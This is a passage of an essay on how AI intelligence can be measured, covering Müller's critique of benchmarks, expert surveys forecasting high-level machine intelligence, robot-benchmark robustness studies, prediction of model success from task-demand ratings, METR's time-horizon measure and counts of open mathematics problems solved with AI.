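The argument still allows some comparisons between systems. If one robot does better than another at every task, any sensible weighting will rank it higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, also works without a common scale. The argument is a stronger objection to the idea that one system is "twice as intelligent" as another,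 and to any ranking of systems with mixed strengths. Whether systems that do well on one test usually do well on others is a separate, statistical question.

Müller (2023) later described intelligence in *Philosophy of AI* as the ability to pursue goals flexibly, and explained flexibility in terms of success in different environments. This is close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Unlike the 2012 definition of a cognitive system, his 2023 description does not require learning from individual experience, so a machine built with all its knowledge could count as intelligent.

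Müller concludes that if intelligence is relative to an environment, people can increase it by changing the environment, just as they made travel easier by building roads and making maps. A family that stuck barcodes on its cups would make its robot more intelligent in this sense. By measure 1, the robot would not have improved, because it could not cope with any more variation than before.

### The Turing test

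In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell which is which. Müller considers the test neither a benchmark nor a measure clearly related to intelligence as a whole. He does not explain why it isn't a benchmark, but his remarks on football suggest it is because the machine's result depends on an interrogator and a human rival who are not standardised.

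In the 2023 overview, Müller argues that Turing very likely meant passing his test to be sufficient but not necessary for intelligence, since animals and people who cannot type may also be intelligent. Müller thinks that whether passing is sufficient depends on whether intelligence is only a matter of behaviour or also of what goes on inside. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the test shows how familiar a machine seems in conversation. If so, it would be a poor guide to progress, because a machine that multiplied large numbers instantly might fail for being too good at arithmetic.

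### A target without a benchmark

Müller and Bostrom had to avoid these problems when they surveyed experts on the future of AI in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They chose professions so that they could ask what a machine can do without relying on a general notion of "human-level" intelligence that some experts would resist. They coined a new term because phrases like "artificial general intelligence" were already associated with particular camps.

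HLMI is a target in the sense Müller uses in his chapter, and he notes there that it is not a benchmark. Nobody has listed the professions, set the tasks or said how to score them. Müller and Bostrom also came to regret the word "most", which could mean most professions or the professions that most people work in. A machine that mastered 60 out of 100 professions would qualify on the first reading, but not on the second if those 60 employed only a fifth of all workers.

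They invited 549 people and received 170 replies, counting some people more than once because they belonged to more than one group. The median replies gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The dates depended a lot on who answered. Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, most of whom presumably thought it achievable, supplied 72 of the replies. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040, while the medians for the other groups (participants in a philosophy of AI conference, members of a Greek AI association and highly cited AI researchers) were between 2048 and 2050.

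Twenty-eight respondents ticked "never" for the 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of the averages, which made the dates earlier. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied, but only three then answered, too few to show whether the majority who had not responded thought differently. Müller and Bostrom say they wanted to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

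### How the wording changes the date

Later surveys kept the name HLMI but changed its meaning. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey team chose this stricter definition partly because it feared that people had taken the older one to mean something fairly modest.

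The median researcher gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years. But when AI Impacts asked about particular jobs first and then about all human occupations, the median was 90 years. This makes little sense if occupations consist of tasks, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Researchers asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% said in 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%.

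The gap persisted in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the survey's 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for full automation of labour, and explains that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts defined full automation by whether machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply, so the difference in definition cannot account for the 69-year gap.

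The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a more precise question in April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same article describes a different threshold, a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

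The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and gave 2050 as the median year if that happens. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 2047. Both dates assume that the panel will agree, so the year with an overall 50% chance is later. For the experts, it is roughly when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), between 2050 and their 75% mark of 2065.

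| Survey | What machines must do | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | about 2056 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | All occupations | about 2106 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | All occupations, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
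| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Differences between the surveys may come from the year or the choice of experts, so the best evidence that wording affects the answers is the gap between differently worded questions in the same year. That gap was 50 years in 2016 and 69 years in 2023, far more than the 13 years by which the date for tasks moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

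The panel's question is also unusual in making the panellists the judges. Artificial general intelligence arrives when more than half of them agree that it has, so they are partly predicting their own future opinions. They may expect that agreement later than it comes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had mostly expected too little, and superforecasters had expected even less.

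## Do benchmark scores show what AI can do elsewhere, or will do next?

Müller's strongest premise is that performance on a benchmark "does not allow induction to performance on a different benchmark or context". He adds that it gives no information about a machine's technology readiness level, an engineering rating of how close a system is to routine use. But he also holds that progress on a good measure implies some progress towards the target. If so, the premise can't be literally true, because the target nearly always lies outside the benchmark.

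Researchers can check the premise by testing the same systems on the benchmark and under other conditions, then comparing the success rates or the rankings. A robot might succeed 95% of the time on the benchmark and 50% elsewhere, but still beat all its rivals in both. A buyer needs the success rate, whereas a researcher choosing between two methods may only need the ranking.

### The missing salad dressing

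LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out written instructions, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Developers mostly use it to test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models, changing one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting, the wording of the instruction or the arm's starting pose. They cite Müller's chapter when they argue that success rates under ideal conditions don't show how well models perform under ordinary variation. The table gives success rates for four of the ten models.

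| Model | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Different starting pose | New background | All seven kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 81.4% | 53.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 65.1% | 21.6% | 73.2% | 61.6% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 34.8% | 15.6% |

Rewording the instructions hurt performance less than most other changes, apparently because the models were largely ignoring the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, it did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the models still tended to go for the soup.

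Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found the same behaviour. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed on the spot where the bottle usually stood. It also fetched the dressing when they typed random letters as the instruction. Two of the three models they tested failed completely once an object stood more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. They blame the benchmark's design, because LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. A model can therefore score well by memorising movements.

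Success rates clearly did not carry over to the changed conditions, but the rankings mostly did. For the ten models Fei and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between standard score and success across all the changed conditions is about 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Three of the ten are versions of one model, so this is weaker evidence than ten separate models would give. Still, the model with the higher LIBERO score was usually the more robust one, even though the researchers themselves consider LIBERO a bad benchmark.

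Better training also narrows the gap. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its success rate under changed conditions rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. In tests with the camera moved, the rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but in tests with a different starting pose it reached only 30.3%. They generated the demonstrations the same way as the test, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of changes.

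### From the simulator to the library

A simulated benchmark with varied scenes can also predict rankings on real robots, at least roughly. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) built one with separate tests for new positions, new objects and new combinations of steps. They compared five methods' results with their ratings on RoboArena, where people judge pairs of real robots without knowing which method controls which. The test for two-armed robots ranked the five in the same order as RoboArena. The single-arm test covered four of them and swapped the middle two.

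The sample was only five methods, and these were not finished systems. Wilcox and colleagues trained each method on simulated data, while the RoboArena versions were trained on data from real robots. When they ran the real-data versions in the simulator, success rates were too low to rank them reliably. So here, too, the order of the methods changed less between settings than their success rates did.

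However, rankings can fail to carry over to other tasks when systems work in different ways. On familiar two-armed tasks, a specialised robot model called π0.5 succeeded 68.7% of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol, a general language model that had no training on the benchmark and controlled the arms through software commands, managed 41.2%. With kinds of object that were not in π0.5's training, π0.5 fell to 18.6%, while GPT-6.1-Sol scored 52.4%. Part of the reversal may come from the mix of tasks, since GPT-6.1-Sol was much better at picking things up than at passing them between hands. But a developer who relied on the familiar-task scores would have chosen the wrong system for a home full of unfamiliar objects.

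Robots in public places meet problems that the tests did not include. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, followed three robots from 2023 to 2025. One cleaned a park, one cleaned a pedestrian underpass, and one helped visitors in a public library. A panel of specialists agreed on measures at a workshop, then evaluated each robot twice on site, moving from controlled conditions towards public operation. They judged how well each robot did its task, how it dealt with people, and whether it was safe and made economic sense.

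Safety testing is the clearest example of testing that does not carry over to other settings. Industrial standards check whether a machine detects people by placing cylinders and cones, some covered in material as dark as black corduroy trousers, in front of its sensors. The standards assume healthy adult workers who know the risks, but a robot in a park may meet a small child who does not know to move away. The safety experts had to adapt the industrial procedures. The panel concluded that different uses can share a procedure for choosing measures but not a fixed set of measures.

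This supports Müller's case for real-life testing and his doubts about what scores show about readiness. It does not show how well laboratory scores predict performance in the field, because the panel did not rank the robots, and a library assistant and a park cleaner have little in common on which to rank them.

### Right once or right every time

Some apparent failures of transfer come mostly from how scores are calculated. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average was 85.8% when only consistent success across a family counted.

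Chance errors alone could account for most of this drop, so it is weak evidence that a right answer to one question does not carry over to its neighbours. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. At 96% the figure is 85%, and at 98% it is 92%. The five models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, so the drop could have been predicted fairly well from their single-try scores.

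Kelly and colleagues' result matters more for what people should want from a score. Someone who relies on a robot every day cares about consistency, and an average doesn't show how quickly small error rates add up. At a 3% error rate per task, a robot that does 20 tasks a day gets through only 54% of days without a mistake.

The errors were also unevenly spread across subjects, with visual perception accounting for 73% of them. Extra reasoning time helped much less on visual perception than on text. A high overall score would therefore be a poor guide for someone who needs a model to interpret images.

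### Predicting success on new tasks

The best evidence against Müller's premise comes from language models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer a question it had not yet been asked. They took 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had a language model rate each one on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question was. Most ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

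A tested model gets an ability level on each scale, roughly the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. In an example from the paper, a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four ability scales, and a question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2.

To make the predictions, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models, using the ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. They compared it with two programs that worked from the text of the questions. The table shows how often each program would rank a randomly chosen question the model got right above a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.50.

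| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From text, with a fine-tuned language model | From text, with averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A figure of 0.75 is far from certainty, but it contradicts the claim that we can infer nothing about performance on one benchmark from results on another. Such inferences can easily fail, though. The third method does well on familiar tasks but slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because it learned features of the wording that happened to correlate with success.

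Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues agree with Müller about plain averages. They point out that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a well-known set of competition mathematics problems doesn't help predict which problems it will solve, and is a poor guide to its score on other mathematics tests. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research, reports that one model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. Müller seems to be roughly right that a single percentage is a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but wrong about the detailed results behind it.

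The method has limits that matter for Müller's subject. Its scales leave out robotics, and its predictions got worse on new benchmarks, especially for models built to reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the prediction score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect that the collection has too few very hard questions to show where strong models fail.

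### Is there one general ability?

Models that do well on one test may tend to do well on others, even without a single scale for intelligence. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two earlier analyses that looked for common factors behind many models' benchmark scores. Ilić and colleagues found one general factor. Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

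Either result means that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so a score gives some information about other tests. But the factor depends on which models the analysts include. Including both tiny and huge models tends to produce a strong general factor, because the huge ones are better at nearly everything. Such a factor is little help to someone choosing between two leading models of similar size.

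A factor shared by many benchmarks may also fail to predict how well models do in practical use. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared scores on ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles often taken as a test of intelligence, with scores on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. People did not reliably prefer models with higher ARC scores, and those models were not reliably better at tasks such as extracting names from a text. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure how widely and reliably a model performs rather than look for an underlying intelligence. But popularity is also only a measure, and developers can optimize for it.

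### From a trend to a forecast

Müller draws no conclusion about forecasting, but his distinction can be applied to it. A forecaster who uses benchmarks to predict abilities first extends a trend in scores, then infers from the predicted score what an AI system will be able to do. The first step can go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a slowdown in investment. The measure-target confusion affects the second step, because a forecaster who mistakes the score for the ability will skip it.

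METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon that makes the translation easier. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

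"Two hours of work" is easier to interpret than "80% on a benchmark", but only if the tasks resemble real work and the scoring resembles a real employer's judgment. METR checked the scoring in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of the code that reviewers examined was ready to use as it stood. In a larger comparison in 2026, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. The models couldn't respond to reviewers' comments, as a human programmer would, so the comparison probably overstates the gap between passing the tests and writing acceptable code.

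A gap like this has little effect on a forecast if it stays proportionally the same. Suppose the horizon on a benchmark is now 8 hours and doubles every seven months. It will reach 512 hours, about three months of full-time work, after six doublings, or 42 months. If the horizon in real work is always a quarter as long, it will reach 512 hours two doublings later, after 56 months. A forecast based on the benchmark will be 14 months too early, however far ahead one looks.

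Now suppose that there is no gap today, but developers aim at the test more every year, so that the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real one doubles every 28 months. The real horizon then doubles only every 9.3 months, because 1/7 − 1/28 = 3/28. It reaches 512 hours after 56 months, as it did with the constant gap, but the delay keeps growing after that. For a project of about 16 working years, which is 12 doublings away, a forecast based on the benchmark would be 28 months too early, compared with 14 months if the gap were constant. Forecasters should therefore worry more about whether the gap is growing than about its size today, and they can find out only by repeating checks like METR's on each new generation of models.

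The gap between scores under standard and changed conditions can also shrink. OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested under changed conditions, scored 97.1% on standard LIBERO and 69.6% under LIBERO-Plus's changed conditions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% and 87.8% for a robot model trained only on the official demonstrations, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% and 80.03% for another model.

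### When scores understate progress

These figures show that a benchmark can also make progress look too small. OpenVLA-OFT and the model in *ΔWAM* are about one percentage point apart on standard LIBERO and 18 points apart under the changed conditions of LIBERO-Plus. Standard scores close to 100% have little room to rise, so anyone who followed only those would have concluded that the field had almost stopped. Developers may since have begun to prepare their models for LIBERO-Plus too, which could explain some of the 18 points. Still, LIBERO-Plus covers many more conditions than the original, and a model that copes with them has improved in a way that roboticists want.

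In mathematics, progress can be measured directly by counting solved open problems, because mathematicians want those problems solved for their own sake, not as a sample of other tasks. Developers also can't have included the answers in the training data, since no answers exist yet. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The record for a single year in that period was four, so a forecaster who assumed the record pace would continue would have expected two in six months.

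djbinder found no sign that AI's results came disproportionately from problems that a single counterexample could settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The count of solved problems still differs from the target. How often papers mention a problem is only a rough guide to its importance, and mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true, which the count leaves out. But the count is much closer to the target than a score on competition questions, and it would be hard to raise without doing mathematics that people care about.

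The count also covers only mathematics. In the same few months, some leading models still miscounted the coffee mugs in Kelly and colleagues' exam.
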